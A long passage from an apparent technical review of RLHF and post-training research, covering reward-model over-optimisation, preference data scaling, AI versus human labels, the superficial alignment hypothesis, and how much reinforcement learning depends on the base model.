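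Length bias also affects how to interpret reports of PPO's success. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested RLHF on three datasets, found that RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer, and questioned earlier claims of improvement from PPO. Length also accounted for part of the improvement in Stiennon and colleagues' PPO summaries. PPO produced long answers because the reward model scored them higher, so a different optimiser with the same preference data might well have done the same.

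### How data and reward-model size set the peak

Gao and colleagues also found formulas for how the true score rises and falls. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. Then

best-of-n sampling: true score = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: true score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a sets how quickly the score rises at first, and b sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. Each method has its own values of a and b. The researchers chose these formulas because they fit the data, not because a theory predicted them. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

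For best-of-n, the true score peaks at a² / 4b, when d = a / 2b. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, or about n = 1,400, and falls back to zero at a KL of 25. Reducing b to 0.15 raises the peak to 1.67. In PPO's formula, log d grows more slowly than d, so the score curves down more gently.

Gao and colleagues varied the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and found that larger reward models gave higher peaks. For PPO, a single value of a fitted every size, and only b fell as the reward model grew. Larger reward models therefore had less damaging errors, but they did not make the early gains faster.

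More preference data also raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once had no effect. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a PPO run into k stages, each with fresh labels and a new reward model, would add b × d × log k to the final score. They assume, but did not test, that a and b stay the same in every stage.

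DPO over-optimises too, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates for DPO and its relatives rise and then fall, following Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Replacing PPO with DPO therefore doesn't remove the limits that come from the preference data.

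### Do better reward models give better policies?

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 with two sizes of reward model and two algorithms. The reward models had the same training data, which mixed preference pairs with maths and code answers labelled right or wrong. These are average scores on five tests of maths, science, code and general knowledge, where the SFT model scored 50.7:

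| Answers per prompt | Reward model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 16 | 9 billion parameters | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 32 billion parameters | 53.6 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model added 0.6 to 1.6 points, whereas switching between PPO and GRPO changed the score by at most 0.3. But on AlignBench, which tests open-ended answers in Chinese, policies trained with the smaller reward model did better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have overfitted the noise in human preferences. A larger reward model is therefore more likely to help on questions with right or wrong answers than on those where the answer is a matter of taste.

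The policy also captured only part of each improvement. Using the reward model to choose the best of several answers brought much larger gains than training the policy on it, so either the training or the reward model's reliability on new answers limited the policy's gains.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the second possibility by retraining the reward model on the same labels, with more weight on answers that the current policy is likely to write. In a test on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate was 57.0% with ordinary PPO, 62.9% with two rounds of the corrected method and 70.4% with three. GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training data and judged the results, so these figures measure how well training captured that model's preferences. They still show that PPO can reach a much higher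 win rate with the same labels when the reward model is retrained to fit the current policy.

### Does more preference data keep helping?

Adding prompts to PPO training, unlike adding preference labels, brings no new information about what people want. Hou and colleagues ran PPO on more than 200,000 prompts with an already trained reward model. The reward rose throughout, but scores on maths and code levelled off early. Extra prompts can also make the model worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) selected PPO prompts from a newly collected pool, and using 20% or 50% of the pool produced a worse final model than using 10%. The paper's explanation is that good prompts are scarce.

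Hou and colleagues found that reward models trained on maths problems kept improving with more preference data, and that adding questions helped more than adding answers to the same questions. Relevance can matter more than quantity. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF produced a reward model that did better on some RewardBench tasks than one trained on 140,000 examples from Anthropic's dialogues. They also found that enlarging a dataset often brought no improvement on that benchmark.

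Returns from more preference data seem to diminish when the dataset is fixed in advance. Scores for *BridgeAlign* (2026), a method for questions in the humanities and social sciences, improved quickly over the first 38,000 preference pairs and more slowly over the remaining 170,000 or so. The scores all come from a single training run, so some of the slowdown may reflect the usual course of training.

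Researchers at Google DeepMind got much more from each label by choosing which answers to compare. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with a variant of REINFORCE. The offline version used only labels on the starting model's answers, while the new version updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. The new version also generated several answers to each prompt and used the reward model's estimated uncertainty about them to choose which two to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the offline version trained on 200,000.

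The paper projects that a million labels collected this way would be as useful as a billion collected offline, but that extrapolates far beyond the experiment. The experiment also used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of human raters, who may be less consistent. Even so, the tenfold saving fits the theory that online preference training needs far fewer comparisons when each new pair gets a fresh label.

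Asghari and colleagues cite Hou and colleagues as evidence that ordinary RLHF barely benefits from more preference data. This overstates the finding, because the plateau appeared when prompts were added, and the reward models did improve with more labels. Asghari and colleagues' own result also makes it harder to separate the effects of data and algorithm, because their algorithm selects which data to collect.

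### Human and AI labels

If human preference data made RLHF work, replacing the human labels should make it worse. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested this with the same answer pairs and the same algorithm, REINFORCE with a baseline. One reward model learned from the original human labels and the other from labels by PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. The policy was a much smaller PaLM 2 model, and people judged the results:

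| Measure | SFT | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate against SFT | | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue, win rate against SFT | | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue, harmless answers | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, people liked models trained on AI labels and models trained on human labels about equally. The models trained on AI labels did better on harmlessness. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, and adding human labels to them brought no improvement.

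A large model passing its knowledge to a small one could explain part of the benefit, but not all of it. When a model the same size as the policy labelled the summaries, the trained policy still beat the SFT model 68% of the time. In another experiment, on helpful dialogue, the starting model scored the policy's answers directly, without a reward model, and the trained policy beat the starting model in 66% of comparisons. These results fit Swamy and colleagues' argument that judging an answer is easier than writing one.

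These results suggest that people don't have to label each pair, at least for summaries and ordinary dialogue. Human judgement was still necessary, because PaLM 2 had already learned from human writing and instructions, and the tests relied on human judges. Lambert describes AI feedback as a way to replace or supplement human labels, and notes that developers now also use it to score answers against written criteria.

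AI judges can also be biased. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of stories. When one story was by a person and the other by a language model, the test always counted the human story as better, but the reward models tended to favour the machine-written one. They were therefore much less accurate on these pairs than on pairs written entirely by language models. A reward model trained with human-written stories did better. The human story won't be better in every pair, but if it usually is, a policy trained on a judge with this bias would learn to write less like a good human author, whichever algorithm trained it.

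## How much depends on the base model?

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy writes, and the base model and SFT determine those answers at the start of training. Some researchers make the stronger claim that the base model already has nearly all the behaviours of a good assistant, and that fine-tuning mostly selects among them. If so, PPO, DPO and plain imitation are different ways of making much the same selection, and the result depends mainly on pretraining.

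The exact solution of the RLHF objective seems to support this, because it only reweights the reference model's probabilities. But reweighting can turn a very rare answer into the usual one, and most people would call that learning something new. So whether the claim holds depends on how rare the wanted behaviours are in the base model, and on whether training can find them.

### A thousand examples, or three

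In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use when talking to people. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves in the style of a helpful assistant.

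Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 new prompts. They rated its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003, OpenAI's PPO-trained model, 65% of the time, and those of GPT-4 43% of the time. Text-davinci-003 had a different base model, so the comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. In a fairer comparison, the crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset.

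A follow-up experiment on conversation is more persuasive. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and the model failed on 15 of 42 replies in ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model how conversation works, so LIMA had probably learned most of that in pretraining.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base and fine-tuned models token by token. They collected answers to 1,000 prompts from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained with RLHF. At each position, they gave the base version the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The rest were mostly words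 such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while factual words mostly appeared where the two models agreed.

The percentages make the models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model was continuing text that the chat model had already written. It would have chosen a different token at about 22% of positions. Even if these disagreements were evenly spread, a base model writing its own answer would typically diverge from the chat model's within the first four or five tokens, and the disagreements were more common near the start. A single token such as "cannot" can also turn an answer into a refusal.

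Lin and colleagues then tried to get good answers from base models without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three sample exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in all, before the user's question. OpenAI's models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. These are the averages:

| Base model | Simple prompt | URIAL prompt | Fine-tuned version |
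|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Three examples therefore produced most of the improvement these judges could detect. But the examples themselves drew on preference training. Lin and colleagues wrote them in the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with numbered lists and friendly summaries, and suggested that ChatGPT uses so many lists because its reward model learned from human feedback. The prompt shows that a base model can adopt a style people like once someone has identified that style.

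URIAL also worked less well when *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested it with more base models on MT-Bench. It matched the official fine-tuned version only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, the two models on which it had originally won. It scored significantly worse on the benchmark's follow-up questions, perhaps because the prompt has no example of a longer conversation. Lin and colleagues had themselves warned that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still require fine-tuning.

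### What imitating ChatGPT transfers

If fine-tuning mainly changes style, a weak model trained on a strong model's answers should acquire the strong model's style but not its abilities. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found roughly this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

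The imitation models had certainly picked up the style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untrained LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. ChatGPT itself, asked a second time, used a list 83% of the time. Factual knowledge was another matter. These are scores on Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
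|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation lowered the scores. Some of that decline may reflect style, because the test requires an exact match and a correct but chatty answer can fail it. Increasing the size of the base model, by contrast, steadily improved benchmark results, so Gudibande and colleagues advised open-source developers to work on better base models.

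In the last row, however, about 6,000 narrowly targeted examples closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. The experiment can't show whether the model learned new facts or learned to give its existing knowledge in the few words that the test expects.

The gap between the crowd workers' ratings and the test scores also matters because RLHF research relies heavily on such ratings. People without expertise often missed confident errors, so a study that measures only which answers people like will tend to overstate what fine-tuning contributes and understate what the base model contributes.

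### How superficial is superficial?

Later critics found tasks for which a little training in style isn't enough. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned a base model either on LIMA's 1,000 examples or on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task-specific examples worked far better for school maths and multi-step reasoning questions. If the base model had already been good at maths and lacked only the right format, LIMA's examples should have been nearly as useful. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that a worked solution is also a format, which LIMA's examples didn't teach.

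This argument can't be settled without definitions of "knowledge" and "format". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. A program with access to a model's weights only has to supply what the model lacks, such as a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, given a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

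Nobody can compute the shortest program that performs a task well, but any program that does so gives an upper limit on that length. Using models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a program of 151 kilobytes could be enough for strong performance on some tasks. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up roughly 90,000 times as much space.

They compared training stages and found that strong performance first became possible with the pretrained models, but getting the most out of those models could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training (all the fine-tuning that follows pretraining), programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same performance. On this account, pretraining supplies the ability and post-training makes it much easier to use. However, program length doesn't measure the work of finding the program.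 A small change to a model may still take a long run of reinforcement learning to discover, so a short program doesn't mean the algorithm is unimportant.

Fine-tuning can also change more of a network than the superficial alignment hypothesis suggests. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how models use the information they hold about a text to answer questions about it. Post-training changed how the models used this information through weights in the early layers, and it affected the quality of their judgements as well as the format. The paper concludes that the hypothesis holds for how the models represent the text, but not for the model as a whole.

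The choice between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning doesn't determine whether a model gains a new ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that SFT on good demonstrations can teach a model things it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty may only amplify what it already does.

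### Do base models catch up if they get more attempts?

Most of the evidence on reinforcement learning and base models comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so it may not apply to training on human preferences. A base model may very rarely give the right answer to a maths problem, but it fairly often shows the qualities that people usually judge, such as clarity and politeness.

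Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model solves each of them 5% of the time, while the trained model solves seven of them 90% of the time and the other three never:

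| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 70% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems eventually.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared several Qwen2.5 base models and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k grew. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest school maths problems it had solved, they found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems.

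They also trained models with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO. The differences between algorithms were minor compared with the gap between each trained model's single-attempt score and the base model's pass@256. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could enable a model to solve a wider range of problems.

A higher pass@k is often of little use in practice, because someone who receives 128 answers, one of them correct, still has to find out which one it is. Raising single-attempt accuracy from 5% to 63% would be a large improvement even if the trained model could never solve the other three problems. Pass@k also depends on how many attempts are allowed, since randomly generated text would eventually include a correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number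 to run.

Other researchers dispute that this is a general limit. Wen and colleagues argue that RLVR can extend what a model can solve, and Yuan and colleagues report that it can teach a model to combine skills it already has, according to the literature review in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026). The same review cites *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that new abilities may appear when training continues for long enough on hard problems. By contrast, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) cites Karan and Du's finding that a cleverer way of sampling from a base model can, without further training, match or beat reinforcement learning.

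### Why rare behaviour is hard to reinforce

If a model answers a problem correctly with probability 0.0001, a batch of 64 attempts will contain only wrong answers more than 99% of the time. RLOO and GRPO get no learning signal from such a batch, and neither does PPO if its value model correctly predicts failure.

Even when the objective strongly favours correct answers, training can't move towards them until the current policy happens to write one. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the policy that maximises the objective multiplies the starting odds of being correct by exp(20), about 485 million. That would raise a starting probability of 0.0001 to more than 99.99%, but training gets no signal in that direction if none of the sampled answers is correct.

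Training on human preferences suffers less from this, because a reward model can rank 64 mediocre answers, training can move the policy towards the best of them, and later rounds can build on that improvement. This works only if the reward model ranks the intermediate steps correctly.

### Changing the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this mechanism by changing how likely a behaviour was before reinforcement learning began. The behaviour was writing a particular line about life and a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*. They made one copy of each model more likely to write it by supervised fine-tuning, trained another copy to avoid it, and left a third unchanged. Then they trained all three with a reward for including the exact quotation, less a penalty for extra text.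 These are the probabilities of writing the quotation before and after:

| Model | Raised: before | Raised: after | Unchanged: before | Unchanged: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.8% | 100.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2 7B | 28.75% | 99.6% | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14.04% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 7.96% | 92.5% | 0.31% | 0.71% |

On this task, the starting probability mattered more than model size. The largest model learned nothing when unmodified, while a model less than a fifth of its size learned the task almost perfectly after brief imitation training. The copies that had learned to avoid the quotation started at 0.00% and stayed there.

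Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a contest problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117, which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found 3.9% of the time before reinforcement learning. Training that rewarded only the final answer raised this to just 10.2%. In the quotation task, a model that started at 3.5% had reached 99.9%, so the improvement doesn't depend only on the starting probability.

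Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution for five steps, such as setting up the factorisation correctly, and gave more credit for the later ones. With this denser reward, the trained model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues present this as evidence against Yue and colleagues' view, because reinforcement learning had taught the model to do something it had rarely done before.

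But a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it could already solve the problem. In the experiments that started from a measured success rate of 0.00%, partial credit never led to the exact quotation or the correct final answer. The copy trained to avoid 117 did earn more partial credit, and its average reward rose to about 0.6. That is also the reward for answering 118, which comes from counting the pair (0, 0) twice, so the copy may have learned nearly the whole solution and still answered 118.

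The result therefore shows that a better reward can make a rare behaviour common, which is very important in practice. It does not show that a reward can create a behaviour the model never produces. The researchers also designed the reward for a single problem whose solution they knew. To get the same benefit, developers would need a reliable way to give partial credit on thousands of problems.

### Selecting a strategy and improving it

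Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning uses the methods a model already has. They invented a form of arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of numbers, so that the model couldn't simply rely on maths from pretraining. The model had to find either the result of several operations on a given starting number or the starting number that led to a given result.

They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve these problems by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method at random. Working forwards suits the first kind of problem and working backwards the second. The examples had two to five operations. The researchers then used GRPO, with a reward only for the correct final answer, on problems with either two to five operations or six to nine. These are the success rates on the longer problems:

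| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.5% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO on short problems | 18.4% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO on long problems | 50.8% | 58.3% | 95.7% |

The model that could already use both methods learned within about 40 training steps which to use for each problem, which accounted for most of its improvement. The other models never acquired the method they lacked. Reinforcement learning also made existing methods more reliable, but only on problems harder than those in the SFT data. The backward-only model's success rate on problems suited to its method rose from 38.9% to 96.0% with long problems and fell to 25.6% with short ones.

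The same pattern held for combining skills. When the SFT data included problems with two linked parts, GRPO extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without such examples, GRPO brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that their result conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding. Their experiments used one small model and at most 1,000 training steps, so a longer run might have turned out differently.

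In both this experiment and the one with the film quotation, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplied the behaviour that reinforcement learning later amplified. The starting model limits reinforcement learning, and developers can change that model with a few thousand examples. Some of the apparent dependence on the base model is therefore dependence on the SFT data.

### A limit on every algorithm

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove how hard it can be to go beyond what the starting model can do. They study a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer. Each prompt has a single correct answer of N tokens, each from a vocabulary of size k. They also assume that some setting of the last layer scores every correct token above the alternatives by a margin γ.

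Suppose the base model gives the correct answer with probability α. A variant of REINFORCE can then raise that probability to 1 − ε after roughly

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, where a query is one check of one answer and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. If α is 10%, the first term is only 10. If the base model does no better than random guessing, α is 1/k^N, and the first term becomes k^N. With a vocabulary of just 10 tokens and answers of 20 tokens, that is 10^20.

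The average error across prompts after training depends on how many prompts the base model has almost no chance of answering correctly. If it has at least a 10% chance of answering correctly on 98% of prompts and guesses at random on the rest, training can reduce the error to about 2% with relatively few queries. Reducing it much further can require a number of queries that grows exponentially with answer length.

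The theorem also includes a lower bound. In the worst case, any algorithm that can consult the base model and check only complete answers needs about as many queries, so replacing PPO with another such algorithm wouldn't help much. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also analyse a version that limits probability ratios to between 1/ζ and ζ, much as clipping does. This multiplies their bound by ζ², or 1.44 when ζ is 1.2. In this analysis, such a detail changes the number of queries by a modest factor, while a poor base model can make the number astronomically large.

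If correctness is rewarded after every token, the learner can find the first correct token, keep it, and go on to the second, so the number of queries grows with N × k instead of k^N. In the example, that is 200 instead of 10^20, before the other factors. The researchers also trained a small artificial model on 32 groups of prompts, four of which had a starting probability below 10^−12. Those four stayed at zero with rewards for complete answers but improved with token-by-token rewards.

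Real language models may do better than this worst case. Most questions have many acceptable answers, and training changes the whole network, so progress on easy prompts can help with hard ones. The proof also assumes a reward of 0 or 1, so it doesn't directly cover a reward model that grades answers by human preference.

### Random rewards and the trouble with using one model family

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model already does, even a meaningless reward might sometimes help. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that random or incorrect rewards improved the maths scores of some Qwen models. As Clay and colleagues describe the results, other model families didn't benefit consistently. Qwen2.5-Math also began to use code in its reasoning more often, a habit from pretraining that the random rewards didn't specifically favour.

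Clay and colleagues reproduced the effect by giving each answer a random reward between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math 7B improved on two maths tests when trained on 100 maths prompts, but when trained on 10,000 prompts from ordinary conversations, it barely improved on one test and got worse on the other. They also trained a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model from the Allen Institute for AI on 100 maths prompts with random rewards. Its score on school maths fell from 86% to about 32%, although its general knowledge hardly changed.

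They explain this by noting that a model samples its most likely answers most often, so those answers receive the most random rewards. Training repeatedly on a few prompts then strengthens the model's existing habits, which happened to be good in Qwen's case. The explanation is incomplete, because a reward unrelated to the answer doesn't push the model in any particular direction on average. Chance differences between batches, or some part of the algorithm such as clipping, must turn the noise into a consistent change. Clay and colleagues deliberately didn't vary the algorithm, so their experiment can't show which.

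This is a serious problem for comparisons of algorithms that use only Qwen models. An algorithm may score higher because it learns more from the reward, or because it more quickly strengthens maths behaviour Qwen already has. Researchers can check which by adding a run with random rewards and repeating the comparison on a second model family. Most of the maths models Yue and colleagues used were from the Qwen family, and the AsyPPO experiments on small value models used the newer Qwen3. The main comparisons of PPO with REINFORCE and RLOO on human preference data used Pythia, Llama and Gemma, so they don't depend on Qwen's peculiarities.

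## Which factor moves results most when several are varied together?

Most experiments so far change one factor and keep the others fixed, each with its own models and tests, so it is hard to compare factors across them. A better dataset may add three points to a benchmark average in one project, and a different algorithm may add seven points of win rate in another, but nobody can convert one into the other. A few projects have varied several factors with the same models and tests, which at least puts the effects on one scale.

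### Why a ranking needs a range

Suppose a team trains one model on two datasets with two algorithms and gets these scores, which are invented:

| | Algorithm X | Algorithm Y |
|---|---|---|
| Poor dataset | 50 | 53 |
| Good dataset | 59 | 62 |

The good dataset adds 9 points over the bad one with either algorithm, and algorithm Y adds 3 points with either dataset, so data looks three times as important. Another team compares the same good dataset with a decent one, which scores 58 with algorithm X and 61 with algorithm Y. For this team, the good dataset adds only 1 point, while algorithm Y still adds 3. Both teams measured correctly, and they disagree only because the first team included a bad dataset.

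Which factor matters most therefore depends on which datasets, algorithms and models are compared. Statistical analysis can't remove this dependence. Analysis of variance, for example, divides the total variation in a grid of results among the factors. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a bilingual pretraining study that uses this method, warns that the shares depend on which values of each factor are in the grid.

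The invented scores are also simpler than real ones, because each factor adds the same amount regardless of the other's setting. Real factors often interact, so the benefit of one depends on the other and neither has a single effect size.

### Data, algorithm and reward model in one setup

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* varied more of the relevant factors than any other study of preference training discussed here. The researchers started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2, and averaged the results of 11 benchmarks over six categories, such as coding and safety. These are the main effects:

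| Change | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Worst to best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | +9.5 (51.5 to 61.0) |
| Llama 2 13B to Llama 3 8B as base model, after SFT | +4.5 (56.8 to 61.3) |
| SFT only to DPO on the best dataset | +4.2 (56.8 to 61.0) |
| DPO to PPO, averaged over five datasets | +0.7 |
| 13B to 70B reward model, with PPO | +0.6 (62.2 to 62.8) |
| More maths and code prompts, with PPO and the 70B reward model | −0.4 (62.8 to 62.4) |

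"Unpacking DPO and PPO" ranks preference data as having the largest effect on results, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and then the prompts used in PPO training. The ranking does not include the base model.

Two datasets account for about half of the 9.5-point range, which shrinks to 4.8 points without them. Both come from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare chatbots, and training on them cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with one and 58.1 with the other. Keeping both datasets but leaving out the safety tests narrows the range of the 14 averages to 5.5 points, and the dataset that had come last then scores slightly better than the SFT model.

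A fairer comparison uses the five datasets on which the researchers tried both algorithms, with the larger ones cut to about 61,000 pairs:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO won on every dataset, but in an analysis of variance, the dataset accounts for 96% of the variation in these ten scores and the algorithm for less than 3%. Without the best and worst datasets, the shares are 91% and 6%. With any two datasets alone, the average gap between them is larger than the average gap between PPO and DPO. So the finding that data mattered more than the choice between PPO and DPO on this overall score doesn't depend on one extreme dataset.

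This result depends on both algorithms working properly. The researchers had tuned DPO and PPO in pilot runs on two of these datasets, but used the datasets themselves largely unchanged. If PPO had performed as poorly as it did on Llama in *Back to Basics*, the algorithm would have looked far more important.

Larger differences between PPO and DPO on individual skills also partly cancel out in the overall score. On average, PPO beat DPO by 2.9 points on coding and 2.3 on safety, but lost by 2.5 on truthfulness. Whether the dataset or the algorithm matters more for coding depends on which algorithm a developer starts with. Models trained with DPO scored between 39.0 and 45.9 on coding depending on the dataset, a range of 6.9 points, because some datasets made the SFT model worse at coding. With PPO, the range was only 2.1 points, less than PPO's average advantage over DPO.

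Data quality covers several factors. The researchers made three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with answers from strong, middling or weak models, and DPO scored 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. The three sets may have differed much less in quality than the models did, because the preferred answer was the best one that any model in the group had written, and even a group of weak models will often produce a decent answer. The result may therefore not contradict Pan and colleagues, who sorted individual answers by quality and found that the quality of the preferred answer matters most.

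### Changing the reward model and base model

Improving the reward model raised scores when the reward model was tested directly, but did little for the policy trained with PPO. Using the 13-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model raised the average on the relevant tests by 5.8 points, and using the 70-billion-parameter one raised it by 10.3. After PPO training, the larger reward model's advantage was only 0.6 points, most of it from school maths. Training the smaller reward model on four times as much data raised its benchmark score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it did slightly worse than before.

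The researchers then repeated the main steps with Llama 3 8B, a newer and smaller base model. Switching from DPO to PPO added 0.8 points, and switching to the 70B reward model added another 0.9, so the algorithm and the reward model swapped second and third place in their ranking. The differences between the two are too small to support either order.

The newer base model scored 4.5 points higher than the older one after SFT but only about 3 points higher after DPO or PPO, so preference training narrowed the gap. With PPO and the large reward model, the older model scored 62.8, compared with 61.3 for the newer model with SFT alone.

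Prompts ranked last, yet adding maths and code prompts lowered the score by 6.9 points on Llama 3, compared with 0.4 on Llama 2. The reasoning score on Llama 3 fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The researchers don't explain the drop, and it may be one failed run, but it is larger than the effect of changing the base model, the algorithm or the reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a policy trained with PPO did much worse when its reward model had started from a different model than the policy had, or had trained on different prompts from those used for PPO. A reward model's quality therefore can't be judged without knowing which policy it will train.

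### Does model size outweigh the algorithm?

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, put 51 training methods into one program and carried out about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models. Li ranks model scale first, at about 50 percentage points, followed by the training paradigm (about 10), online against offline training (about 9) and the loss function (about 1). Data is missing from the list because every run used the same school maths problems, from GSM8K. The main comparison doesn't include PPO either. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

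| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 7B, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 | not reported |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| Online training (a form of GRPO) | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and corrects for the length of the answers.

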